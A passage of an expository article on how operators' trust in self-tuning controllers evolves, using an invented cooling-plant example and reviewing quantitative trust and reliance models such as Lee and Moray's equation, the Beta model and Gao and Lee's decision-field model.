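# Operator trust and self-tuning controllers: when they reinforce each other and when they settle

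## The operator, the self-tuning controller and the safety margin

In supervisory control, an automatic controller runs a process while a human operator sets its targets and limits, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Power stations, airliners, ships and chemical works run this way much of the time. Traditionally, an engineer tunes the controller when the plant starts up, and it then behaves the same way until somebody tunes it again.

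A self-tuning controller ("learning" and "adaptive" mean the same here) changes its own settings while in service, using the performance it measures. This makes it harder to supervise, because it is no longer quite the same controller that the operator came to trust. It also creates a feedback loop in which the operator judges the controller mostly by its visible results, and that judgement affects how much freedom it gets, including the freedom to keep changing itself. The loop may settle or reinforce itself, and in either case it can leave the process less safe than it looks.

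### A cooling plant

In an example with invented numbers, a plant pumps cooling water through a factory. Higher pressure drives more water through the pipes and so gives more cooling, but at 7 bar a relief valve opens and the plant shuts down. A controller measures the pressure every second and moves a control valve to hold the pressure at a target, which starts at 6 bar. The controller's gain is how far it moves the valve for a given error in pressure. With a gain of 1, the pressure varies by about 0.3 bar either side of the target as machines in the factory start and stop.

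Every night, the controller compares the day's pressure errors with those of earlier days, and if a higher gain went with smaller errors, it raises the gain slightly. The operator, who has a dozen other machines to watch, sets upper limits on the gain and the pressure target. These two limits define the controller's authority to act and retune itself. The operator can also work the valve by hand or switch the controller off.

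The safety margin is the distance left before the process becomes unstable or breaks a limit. In the cooling plant, the pressure limit is 7 bar. The gain is also limited, because the water and valve respond with a delay. A controller that pushes too hard keeps correcting an error that has already gone, so it overshoots, corrects the overshoot, and sets the pressure swinging. Suppose this swinging starts by itself at a gain of 3. Let *m* be the margin, where 1 is the generous margin of the plant's opening state, with a gain of 1 and a target of 6 bar, and 0 is no margin. Raising the gain to 2 uses up half the distance to 3, and raising the target to 6.5 bar uses up half the distance to 7, so either change lowers *m* to 0.5. If the values calculated from gain and pressure differ, *m* is the smaller one. The operator's screen shows the pressure but not *m*.

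### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people come to depend on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or an automatic controller. The operator's trust, *T*, ranges from 0 to 1. Reliance, *r*, is a behavior, measured as the share of control the operator leaves to the controller. It ranges from 0, when the operator works the valve by hand all shift, to 1.

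Lee and See distinguish trusting a controller from using it, two things people often confuse. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors other than trust can also affect what an operator does. An operator who trusts the controller may still work the valve by hand because there isn't time to engage the automatic mode. Another who distrusts it may leave it running because alarms are sounding on three other machines. Anyone who inferred trust from the plant's log of automatic and manual running would misjudge both operators.

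Self-confidence, *S*, is the operator's confidence in controlling the process by hand. Lee and See report that operators tend to favour manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and the automatic controller when the reverse is true. Two operators on the same shift who trust the controller equally can therefore rely on it to quite different degrees.

Operators can also trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See use the term overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of their benefit.

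An operator can overtrust a learning controller even when nothing malfunctions. Trust follows perceived capability, *c*, which is how good the controller looks to the operator. In the cooling plant, the controller looks good because it holds the pressure very well, and the operator is right about that. The mistake, if there is one, is treating steady pressure as evidence about the safety margin.

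### Once round the loop

The gain and *m* both start at 1, and the ceiling on the gain is 1.5. Over some weeks the controller raises the gain to the ceiling. The pressure now wanders by only 0.2 bar, and the line on the operator's screen is visibly flatter. The operator's trust rises, as expected from the experiments that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises, in which people trusted automation more after it succeeded and less after it failed. After a quiet month the operator raises the ceiling to 2. Since the pressure hardly moves, there also seems to be room for a higher target, and the operator sets it to 6.5 bar. The controller raises the gain to the new ceiling, and the wander shrinks to 0.15 bar. The plant now has the best record in its history and half its original margin.

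This sequence can happen without anyone being careless. Each decision is based on real evidence of good performance, but the retuning that produced that performance also reduced the safety margin. Then a valve begins to stick, which increases the delay in the plant, and the pressure starts to swing by itself at a gain of 2 instead of 3. With the original tuning, the valve could have waited for routine maintenance.

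Reduced monitoring makes matters worse. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even when occasional faults occur. A plant near its limit tends to show signs of it, perhaps a few seconds of ringing in the pressure after a sudden change in demand, but an operator who isn't watching at that moment will miss them.

A low margin can also produce a warning, which is a visible sign such as an alarm, an oscillation or a near miss. After a warning, trust falls, the operator lowers the ceilings, the gain comes down and the margin returns. So the outcome depends on which direction of influence is stronger and which acts sooner. In a runaway, a small change in trust or margin grows because each drives the other. In a settled state, both return to their previous values after a small disturbance. A settled state can still be unsafe.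 For example, the plant could stay at a margin of 0.1 for years, stable in this sense but vulnerable to a sticking valve.

### Where the question comes from

This worry predates learning controllers. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) looked back on decades of work at Risø National Laboratory and asked why severe accidents still happened despite all efforts to design safer systems. He described work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of functionally acceptable performance, beyond which lie errors and accidents. Management presses for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. Day-to-day variation gives people plenty of chances to find those easier ways. The drift can continue for a long time because hazardous plants have several independent defences. When one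 lapses, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. Rasmussen interprets the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl in this way: many people's ordinary efforts to save money had set up the accident long before a normal act triggered it. His model is a diagram without equations, and four disasters interpreted in hindsight are weak evidence for a general law. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which at least shows that the mechanism is coherent. In the cooling plant, the nightly retuning creates this pressure, and would do so even if no manager ever mentioned costs.

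Risk compensation is the related idea that people trade a safety improvement for something else. Rasmussen cites traffic studies that found it after the introduction of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. In the strongest version, Wilde's "risk homeostasis", people adapt to keep their perceived risk steady. Rasmussen doubted that anyone acts on so abstract a quantity. He thought people respond to how the system they are controlling handles, and that this keeps them working close to the point where they would lose control. On either account, operators may respond to a bigger relief valve in the cooling plant by setting a higher pressure target. Rasmussen adds that if a redesign makes the loss of control more abrupt, the "improvement" may leave the system less safe than before. A controller that keeps the pressure flat until shortly before it starts to swing is a fair example of this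 abruptness. His evidence is brief, second-hand and about traffic, and it doesn't show how much of an added margin people use up. The amount matters because a plant whose operators use up half of a new margin still has more margin than before.

### What the published models cover

Models of trust usually take the controller's capability as given. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a computational model of how trust, self-confidence and reliance change together. They describe it as a closed loop, and it is one in the sense that the operator's choice between automatic and manual control affects what the operator sees next. But the automation's capability is an input to the model. They checked the model against data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant. The experimental plan fixed the timing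 and size of the faults, and Gao and Lee assumed that the faults alone determined capability. Trust could therefore change who was in control, but not the controller itself.

Control theory usually simplifies the person. McRuer's crossover model, the classic account of a human pilot, represents the pilot as a fixed response. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) models the person steering as a linear response with a reaction delay, in the loop with a controller that follows a reference model. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) lets the pilot adapt, and in its experiments the model produced responses similar to those of human operators. In *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022), Habboush and Yildiz let pilot and controller adapt at once. Their motivation is that adaptive controllers cope well with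 failures and uncertainty but remain uncommon where a human pilot is in the loop, and several flight tests showed the two interacting badly. They prove that the adapting quantities in their model stay bounded if the pilot's delay is below some threshold. However, their pilot adapts only in steering, with a delay, a limit on how far the stick moves and a set of adjustable gains. None of these gains represents trust, and the pilot cannot restrict what the controller may change, which is most of a supervisor's job.

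A few works bridge part of the gap, and the closest is probably *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Williams, Chapman and Manzie, 2024). It models a supervisor's trust, the supervisor's interventions and the dynamics of the autonomous system together, and establishes conditions under which the combined system is stable. It applies the framework to a commander overseeing a swarm of search-and-rescue robots. The example controller corrects errors with a constant coefficient, so it does not retune itself. Letting the coefficient vary would break the framework's assumption that the system's dynamics are convex, which means roughly that they curve in only one direction, because the coefficient would be multiplied by a measurement that also varies. The stability result would then need a new proof.

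Other researchers feed trust back to the machine for a different purpose. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), the automation varies its transparency, or how much it shows of its intent and reasoning, according to the person's estimated trust and workload. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits a trust model to data from 51 participants. It leaves for future work a system that would estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its own reference input to guide that trust to a suitable level. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) surveys experiments in which people and machines adapt to each other. In one, people and a robot carried a table together, and trust was among the measures. None of these works puts trust, online retuning and a shrinking margin into one set of equations. Such a model may well exist under other names,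 since the two fields share little vocabulary, but for now we have to derive the behaviour of the full loop from its two halves.

The closest mathematical model concerns human skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a learner who delegates a fraction of tasks to an AI system. Delegation rises while the AI does better than the learner working alone, and skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. If delegation stays fixed, skill settles at a single level. If delegation responds to performance, the learner ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or delegating everything with no skill left, depending on the starting point. With their default settings, their formula gives a tipping point at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third, so a learner of that skill who begins by delegating 40 per cent of the work eventually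 loses all of that skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar result, in which human capability collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85 on their scale. They check the model against school test scores from 15 countries, which is a loose test because scores move for many reasons.

Both are models of people, and the loop runs through human skill and reliance rather than through retraining the machine, as Huang and Vishnoi note about theirs. Still, skill in these models resembles margin in the cooling plant, because the performance record does not show it and reliance reduces it while the record improves. But lost skill takes long practice to rebuild, whereas an operator who notices the loss in time can restore most of the plant's margin in a minute by lowering two ceilings.

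## How trust rises and falls with experience

An operator who has watched a controller run well for months reacts differently when it performs badly than one who started using it last week. To learn how trust changes over that time, researchers have to ask the same people for ratings repeatedly. *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) was an early study that did this, and much of the later modelling starts from its results.

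### Faults in a pasteurising plant

Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be left on automatic or controlled by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

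Their regression analysis linked the ratings to two things, the occurrence of a fault and the plant's performance, meaning the juice that came out as a share of the juice that went in. But a regression on the current trial alone leaves out memory. As Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series model as well, in which trust also depends on the previous trial. A US Air Force report by Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduces it with all its coefficients. Lee and Moray both commented on that report, which makes a copying error less likely. With *T* for trust on the 1-to-10 scale, *P* for performance from 0 to 100, *F* for the size of the fault and *n* for the trial, the equation is:

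T(n) = 0.570 T(n−1) + 0.062 P(n) − 0.062 × 0.210 P(n−1) − 0.740 F(n) + 0.740 × 0.400 F(n−1)

*F* is coded as 0 when the pump works and as 1, 2, 3 or 4 when its average error is 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent. The equation goes back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, adding older trials did not improve the fit.

If the plant runs without faults at a performance of 80, trust settles at about 9.1. Suppose a fault of size 4 then occurs for one trial and performance falls to 50 (an invented figure). Trust drops to 4.3 on that trial, then recovers to 7.9, 8.4 and 8.7 on the next three. It regains most of the loss after one fault-free trial and the rest more slowly, which agrees with Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), where the effects of faults spread over several trials. If the fault persists and performance stays at 50,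 trust falls to about 1.6.

In the same equation, a lasting 10-point rise in performance eventually raises trust by about 1.1 points, with 0.6 of that on the first trial. A self-tuning controller would gain trust this way in Lee and Moray's model, since better tuning raises *P* and changes nothing else in the equation. Because the equation is linear, it also predicts trust above 10, the top of the scale, when performance exceeds about 88.

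The coefficients are specific to this plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular quantities, and that the model needs measures of performance and faults that another workplace may not have. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to use the model in a fighter cockpit, worried that it was based on a slow process and a narrow range of faults. A simpler equation with fewer borrowed coefficients is more useful for reasoning about controllers in general.

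### The simplest trust equation

Gao and Lee use such an equation in their model of reliance. Without its random noise term, and with trust on the scale from 0 to 1, it is:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s·c(n)

Here *c* is perceived capability on that trial, and *s* is the trust rate, a number between 0 and 1. On each trial, trust moves a fraction *s* of the way from its old value to *c*. With *s* = 1 the operator judges the controller on the latest trial alone, and with *s* = 0 trust never changes. If *c* stays constant and *s* is above 0, trust converges to *c*.

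The table shows two operators who both start at a trust of 0.9. A fault makes the controller look poor, at *c* = 0.1, for three trials, and then a repair returns *c* to 0.9. The numbers are invented.

| Trial | *c* | Trust with *s* = 0.5 | Trust with *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 (fault) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2 (fault) | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 (fault) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
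| 4 (repaired) | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

With *s* = 0.5, three faulty trials lower trust from 0.9 to 0.2, seven eighths of the way to the new level, because half of the remaining gap closes on each trial. After the repair, trust takes four trials to come back to within 0.05 of its old value and seven to come within 0.01. With *s* = 0.1, trust falls by only 0.22 but takes 14 trials to come back to within 0.05. The operator with *s* = 0.5, who lost far more trust, catches up with the other by the second clean trial. A low trust rate therefore limits the loss of trust during a short fault but slows recovery afterwards.

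The same delay applies when a controller improves. If *c* rises by a fixed amount on every trial, trust rises at the same pace but stays (1 − *s*)/*s* trials behind. That lag is one trial at *s* = 0.5 and nine at *s* = 0.1. Lee and Moray's coefficient of 0.570 on the previous rating corresponds to 1 − *s*, which gives a trust rate of roughly 0.43 per trial, though the extra terms for the previous trial make the comparison inexact.

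### Failures weigh more, and trust levels off

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) lists three regularities from earlier experiments. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before, bad experiences usually change it more than good ones, and it levels off over repeated dealings with the same machine. The simple equation includes the dependence on the previous value, but it gives good and bad experiences the same weight, and its trust rate is as high on trial 500 as on trial 5.

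Failures move trust more than successes do partly because of arithmetic. Let *c* be 1 when the machine gets a task right and 0 when it gets it wrong, and suppose trust is 0.9. With *s* = 0.1, a success adds 0.01 and a failure subtracts 0.09. An operator who weighs both equally will therefore show small rises and large drops whenever the machine usually works, because trust near the top of the scale has more room to fall. Two faults in fifty trials, as in the pasteurising plant, cannot show by themselves that people weigh failures more heavily. Researchers need enough failures to estimate the two weights separately.

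Guo and Yang's model does so. It represents a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. One can think of α as a running score of good experience and β as a running score of bad experience. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

T = α / (α + β)

A success raises only α, by a fixed amount *u*, and a failure raises only β, by a fixed amount *v*. The model fits four numbers to each person: the starting scores α and β and the weights *u* and *v*.

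In this model, the same event changes a veteran's trust much less than a newcomer's, even when both start with the same trust. With *u* = 20 and *v* = 50, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, and invented starting scores of α = 80 and β = 20, trust is 0.8. A success raises it to 100/120, or 0.83, and a failure lowers it to 80/150, or 0.53. If the operator has ten times as much experience of the same kind, so that α = 800 and β = 200, trust is still 0.8, but a success raises it by only 0.004 and a failure lowers it by only 0.04.

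The Beta model is the simple equation with a trust rate that varies. If *D* = α + β is the operator's total experience so far, a success moves trust towards 1 at the rate *u*/(*D* + *u*), and a failure moves it towards 0 at the rate *v*/(*D* + *v*). For most people *v* is larger than *u*, so failures have the higher rate. *D* grows with every task, so both rates shrink and trust levels off. In the example, the tenfold increase in experience lowers the rate from 0.17 to 0.02 for a success and from 0.33 to 0.05 for a failure.

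The level at which trust settles is usually not the machine's real success rate. If the machine gets a constant share *q* of its tasks right, trust ends up at:

q·u / (q·u + (1 − q)·v)

With equal weights, trust settles at *q*. With *u* = 20 and *v* = 50, it settles at 0.78 for a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and at 0.62 for one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Weighting failures more heavily therefore leads to lasting undertrust in a machine whose mistakes are visible. Trust in a machine that makes no visible mistakes (*q* = 1) settles at 1, whatever the weights.

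Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' threat alerts. The alerts were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one. For each participant, Guo and Yang estimated the starting assumptions from the other 38, fitted the model to the first 10 ratings and then updated it with every tenth rating. The typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a third model. The comparison was not quite even, because Guo and Yang limited the other models to the same input, the drones' record of successes and failures. The error of Guo and Yang's model rose to 0.085 when it received a rating only every 25 trials.

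The estimated weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes for most participants, which supports an asymmetry beyond what a high starting level of trust would produce by itself. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also found that failures moved trust more than successes did. The 75 participants in that experiment tried to recognise pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and slightly more when the person's own first answer had been right. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. So people partly judge an aid by the outcome. If that carries over to the cooling plant, a burst of swinging pressure that dies away before the relief valve opens will reduce trust in the controller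 less than the same burst followed by a shutdown, although the margin is equally thin in both cases.

A self-tuning controller breaks the Beta model's assumption that the machine's ability stays constant. Guo and Yang name a robot that learns as a case for further research. The model gives all experience equal weight however old it is, which makes sense for a machine that never changes. If a controller retunes every night, most of the score describes settings it no longer uses. Both operators in the example have a trust of 0.8, but the newcomer's trust halves after two failures in a row and the veteran's only after 20. These figures follow from the formula, and nobody has measured them in people over so long a record. If veterans do behave this way, the controller's long good record will delay their response to failures even when a change in the controller has made that record out of date.

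### People who do not fit the pattern

Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. Most followed the pattern above. Oscillators' trust swung widely from trial to trial. Disbelievers kept their trust low throughout, and four people reported almost no trust at nearly every trial. If *c* is taken from the drones' record, the simple equation cannot describe a disbeliever at any trust rate above 0, because predicted trust would eventually rise to the level of the record.

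*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (October 2025), by Williams, Chapman, Little and Manzie, examines the differences more closely. Its 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching a square 50 kilometres wide for 30 survivors. They could widen the formation to cover ground faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they did subtractions at the same time. They reported every rise or fall in their trust, in steps of 5 percentage points. If a participant reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them for a report.

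The model is switched-linear. At each time step, trust is a multiple of its previous value, plus a multiple of performance, plus a constant, as in the simple equation, but the multipliers and the constant switch between two sets of values. One set applies when the swarm is finding survivors faster than its earlier record would suggest, and the other when it is finding them more slowly. Further rules keep trust within its scale. Because performance is relative, a swarm that consistently does well soon stops counting as doing better than expected.

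Control engineers call the multiplier on the previous value a pole. It is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time step, and in the simple equation it equals 1 − *s*. With a pole of 0.5, half of a sudden drop in trust is gone after one step. With 0.9 that takes between six and seven steps, and with 0.99 it takes 69. With a pole of exactly 1, the drop never fades by itself, because trust is then a running total of good and bad news with no level to return to. Williams and his co-authors also tried a version of the model with a longer memory, which gives each person two poles. The smaller pole was always below 0.10, so its effect vanished almost at once, and the larger one lay between 0.9 and 1.00. A single pole close to 1 was therefore enough to describe each person.

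The pole of 0.998 applies to one time step, which appears to be one second in this study, while Lee and Moray's 0.570 applies to a whole trial. At 0.998 per second, about 55 per cent of a disturbance remains after five minutes, which is close to 0.570. The higher pole therefore does not mean that the participants forgave far more slowly than those in the pasteurising plant.

Williams and his co-authors then grouped people by their two poles, one for good spells and one for poor spells. The table gives each group's typical poles and the time it takes half of a disturbance to fade, assuming one-second steps.

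| Group | Share of participants | Pole in poor spells (half-time) | Pole in good spells (half-time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 (about 6 minutes) | 0.997 (about 4 minutes) |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 (about 1 minute) | 0.997 (about 4 minutes) |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 (about 3 minutes) | 0.971 (under half a minute) |

Only the pessimistic group fits the saying that trust is quick to lose and slow to gain. Its trust adjusts about four times as fast in poor spells as in good ones, while the optimistic group's trust adjusts faster in good spells. In the ambivalent group the two speeds are nearly equal, but the grouping reflects only speed, not the strength of the response. This group's multiplier on performance is 24.2 in poor spells and 8.9 in good ones, so a shortfall moves trust almost three times as much as an equal success, though both effects fade at about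 the same speed.

The numbers for the smaller groups are uncertain. The percentages fit a sample of 49 people better than 51, which would make the optimists a group of four. In the pessimistic group, the fitted multiplier on performance is negative in both good and poor spells, which, taken literally, means that finding survivors faster lowered trust. It seems likelier that the measure of performance was a poor match for what these people were watching. In a second session, the group models for pessimists and optimists had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to each person's own first session. Williams and his co-authors attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions. A designer could perhaps rely on the general shape of the equation, but should be wary of fixing an operator's trust rate from a single session.

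### Machines that get better or worse

In most of these experiments the automation has a fixed level of ability, with faults scattered throughout. The closest case to a controller that learns is in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024). Participants named the dominant colour in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. It rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another. A second experiment added a group for which it rose from 70 to 100 per cent.

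Trust in the declining aid started high and fell as the aid got worse, as expected from the simple equation. Trust in the aid that improved from 50 per cent also fell, even though that aid made no mistakes by the end. Only the group that started at 70 per cent came to trust the aid more. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is slow to recover after a person has worked with an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough. They also found that reliability affected trust more strongly as people's confidence in their own ability grew. That confidence matters even more when an operator chooses between the controller and manual control.

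If *c* in the simple equation were the aid's true reliability, trust in the aid that improved from 50 per cent might have dipped at first but would then have climbed almost to 1. Trust actually fell, so either people long remembered the early mistakes or they never perceived the improvement. The Beta model can represent a long memory. With weights of 20 and 50 and a reliability that rises evenly from 50 to 100 per cent, it predicts trust near 0.5 after the 300 trials, far below the aid's reliability by then. But it also predicts that trust climbs from about 0.3 after the early trials, so memory alone explains a slow recovery better than a lasting decline.

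The experiment's design gives some support to the other explanation. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse the more they work with it*, a Dalhousie University blog post that appears to describe the same study, notes that participants received no direct feedback on performance, so anyone who was not checking the aid's answers would not have known that it was improving. On this reading, their trust did follow perceived capability, which stayed low. In a real plant, a controller that began badly will struggle to win trust however good it becomes if the early mistakes are to blame, whereas a clear display of its improvement should bring trust back if the cause is missing feedback.

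Neither obstacle is present in the cooling plant. An engineer tuned the controller before the operator took over, so it starts with decent performance, like the aid that began at 70 per cent. The pressure line on the screen gives the operator the feedback that Rittenberg's participants lacked. Both conditions favour rising trust. If a controller instead starts learning from a poor state and the operator sees all its early errors, the operator may never trust it enough for its authority to grow. The runaway would then not occur, because the controller would go unused.

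### Failures on show, margin out of sight

Participants in all these experiments judged automation by its results, such as a pump delivering the wrong flow, a drone missing a threat or an aid recommending the wrong picture. When researchers changed the quality of the automation without telling participants, the change was also visible in the results. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, for instance, participants classified ships with an aid whose accuracy changed unannounced from 90 or 60 per cent to 75 per cent, so it gave more or fewer wrong answers, which they could have counted.

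The loss of margin in the cooling plant produces no wrong answers to count. Suppose performance rises from 80 to 85 on Lee and Moray's scale as the controller raises its gain, while the margin falls from 1 to 0.5. In their equation, the fault term stays at zero and trust rises from 9.1 to 9.7. In the Beta model, this is a string of successes, and in the switched-linear model, it is performance at or slightly above expectations. All three models would fit such an operator's ratings well, and each would predict exactly the same trust if the margin had stayed at 1.

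Rittenberg and colleagues' declining aid is a poor stand-in for a controller that is losing margin, because people saw that aid getting worse. Until something goes wrong, the operator of the cooling plant is in the position of the people whose aid improved from 70 per cent. None of these studies includes a group for whom performance improved while safety declined, so the claim that trust would rise in that case is inferred from the general finding that people respond to what they see. The inference seems safe as long as the operator has no other source of information. It is weaker for an experienced engineer who knows that a high gain reduces the margin and who may look at the controller's settings as well as the pressure.

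The experiments also made people pay attention. Participants rated their trust after every trial, or the simulation stopped until they did. In his fourth pasteurisation experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which fits Lee and See's point about reduced monitoring. People prompted every minute have little chance to stop watching, so the measured trust rates probably overstate how quickly a busy operator would react to early signs of trouble.

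Participants in the drone study had little at stake beyond a bonus of up to five dollars, and their sessions lasted about an hour. Raeth and Reising cite experiments by Riley in which, once automation had proved unreliable, people relied on it less when its errors could have more severe consequences. They added a term for danger to Lee and Moray's equation so that trust would recover less fully in combat, and they modeled experienced pilots as weighing a longer history than novices. But they had no trust ratings from such conditions, and they call the result preliminary. An operator whose mistakes could flood a factory may well lose trust faster after an alarm than a student does after a wrong answer about a picture. How much faster is unknown, because the published trust rates come from outright faults and wrong answers, not from near misses or warnings that the margin is low.

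## How operators choose between the controller and manual control

A change in trust affects the plant only if it changes what the operator does. The operator's actions also depend on their self-confidence and on whether they are already running the plant by hand.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In a 1994 article with the same title as Lee's dissertation, Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare trust with self-confidence. They use the automatic controller when trust is higher and manual control when self-confidence is higher. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, reproduce the equation behind this rule. With *r* for reliance, it is:

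r(n) = φ r(n−1) + A₁ [T(n) − S(n)] + A₂ B + a(n)

The first term carries over a fraction φ of the previous trial's reliance, so operators tend to keep doing what they did before. The second term is the comparison, weighted by A₁. *B* is the operator's bias towards automatic or manual control regardless of the ratings, and *a* is random variation.

Suppose φ and A₁ are both 0.5 and the bias term adds 0.25 (invented numbers). An operator whose trust exceeds their self-confidence by 0.3 settles at a reliance of 0.8. If trust then drops to 0.3 below self-confidence and stays there, reliance falls to 0.5 on the first trial, 0.35 on the second and 0.28 on the third, approaching 0.2.

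In his dissertation, Lee tested the equation on people running the simulated pasteurising plant. Trust, self-confidence and individual bias together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment replicated the result with different faults, and the biases the equation assigned to individuals matched their general attitudes to automation. These are good fits for human behaviour, but the equation includes past reliance as a predictor, so it would fit fairly well for anyone whose reliance rarely changes.

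The equation also allows an operator to use the controller for, say, 35 per cent of a trial, but operators seldom do this. Gao and Lee looked at data from a later experiment with the same kind of plant and found that participants spent nearly every trial either entirely in automatic or entirely in manual. Their own model therefore treats reliance as a switch between the two modes.

### From belief to decision

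Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person choosing between two options imagines different outcomes in turn, and each shifts their preference a little toward one of them. They decide when the preference crosses a threshold.

In Gao and Lee's example, either the controller or the manual equipment develops a fault. Relying on the controller loses 500 points if the controller is faulty and gains 500 if the manual equipment is. Manual control gains 200 points if the controller is faulty and loses 200 if the manual equipment is. If the operator gives weight *w* to the possibility of a controller fault, the controller's advantage is 700 − 1400*w* points. This is +140 at *w* = 0.4 and −140 at *w* = 0.6, so a small shift in attention reverses the preference. In the theory, such shifts explain why the same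 person, with the same information, does not always choose the same way.

The original theory covers one decision at a time. Gao and Lee linked successive decisions through the operator's beliefs about what the controller and manual control can do. Let *C* be the controller's true capability and *c* the operator's belief about it, which is the perceived capability of the earlier sections. At each step, the belief changes in one of two ways:

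- If the operator can see how the controller performs: c(n) = c(n−1) + [C(n−1) − c(n−1)] / b₁
- If not: c(n) = c(n−1) + [c(0) − c(n−1)] / b₀

In the first case, the belief moves towards the truth. The parameter b₁, which is at least 1, describes how well the display conveys the controller's capability. At b₁ = 1 the belief matches the last true value exactly, and at b₁ = 100 it hardly moves. In the second case, the operator has no new information, and the belief drifts back to the initial impression c(0), slowly if b₀ is large. The belief *h* about manual control follows the same two equations, using the operator's true manual skill.

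Trust then follows *c* through the simple trust equation, with random noise, and self-confidence follows *h* in the same way at the same rate *s*.

The operator's preference for the controller is the difference:

P(n) = T(n) − S(n)

Operators switch from manual to automatic when *P* rises above a threshold θ and back to manual when *P* falls below −θ. Between these values, they stay in their current mode.

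### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an experiment by See, in which 24 people ran the pasteurising plant in four-minute trials. Each trial began under automatic control, and participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Half of them heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, while the others heard meaningless noise. Every participant faced two series of faults, one affecting the automatic control and one the manual control, and the faults grew over ten trials. Half the participants had the faults in the automatic control first.

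For each of 28 consecutive trials, Gao and Lee compared the share of participants at each level of reliance with the share among 100 simulated operators. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions. In the condition with sound and manual faults first, the correlation between the model's values and participants' ratings was 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence. The lowest correlation was 0.47, for self-confidence with noise and manual faults first, mostly because one participant lost confidence drastically as soon as the faults began.

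Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly to fit the same data, so these percentages do not show how well the model would predict a new group of operators. Their fits for other parameter values are more informative because they show which parts of the model matter. The table gives some of these fits for the condition with sound and manual faults first.

| Setting | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
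| Chosen values (θ = 0.27, *s* = 0.5, b₁ = 2) | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| Trust never responds to capability (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| Trust follows belief at once (*s* = 1) | 77% |
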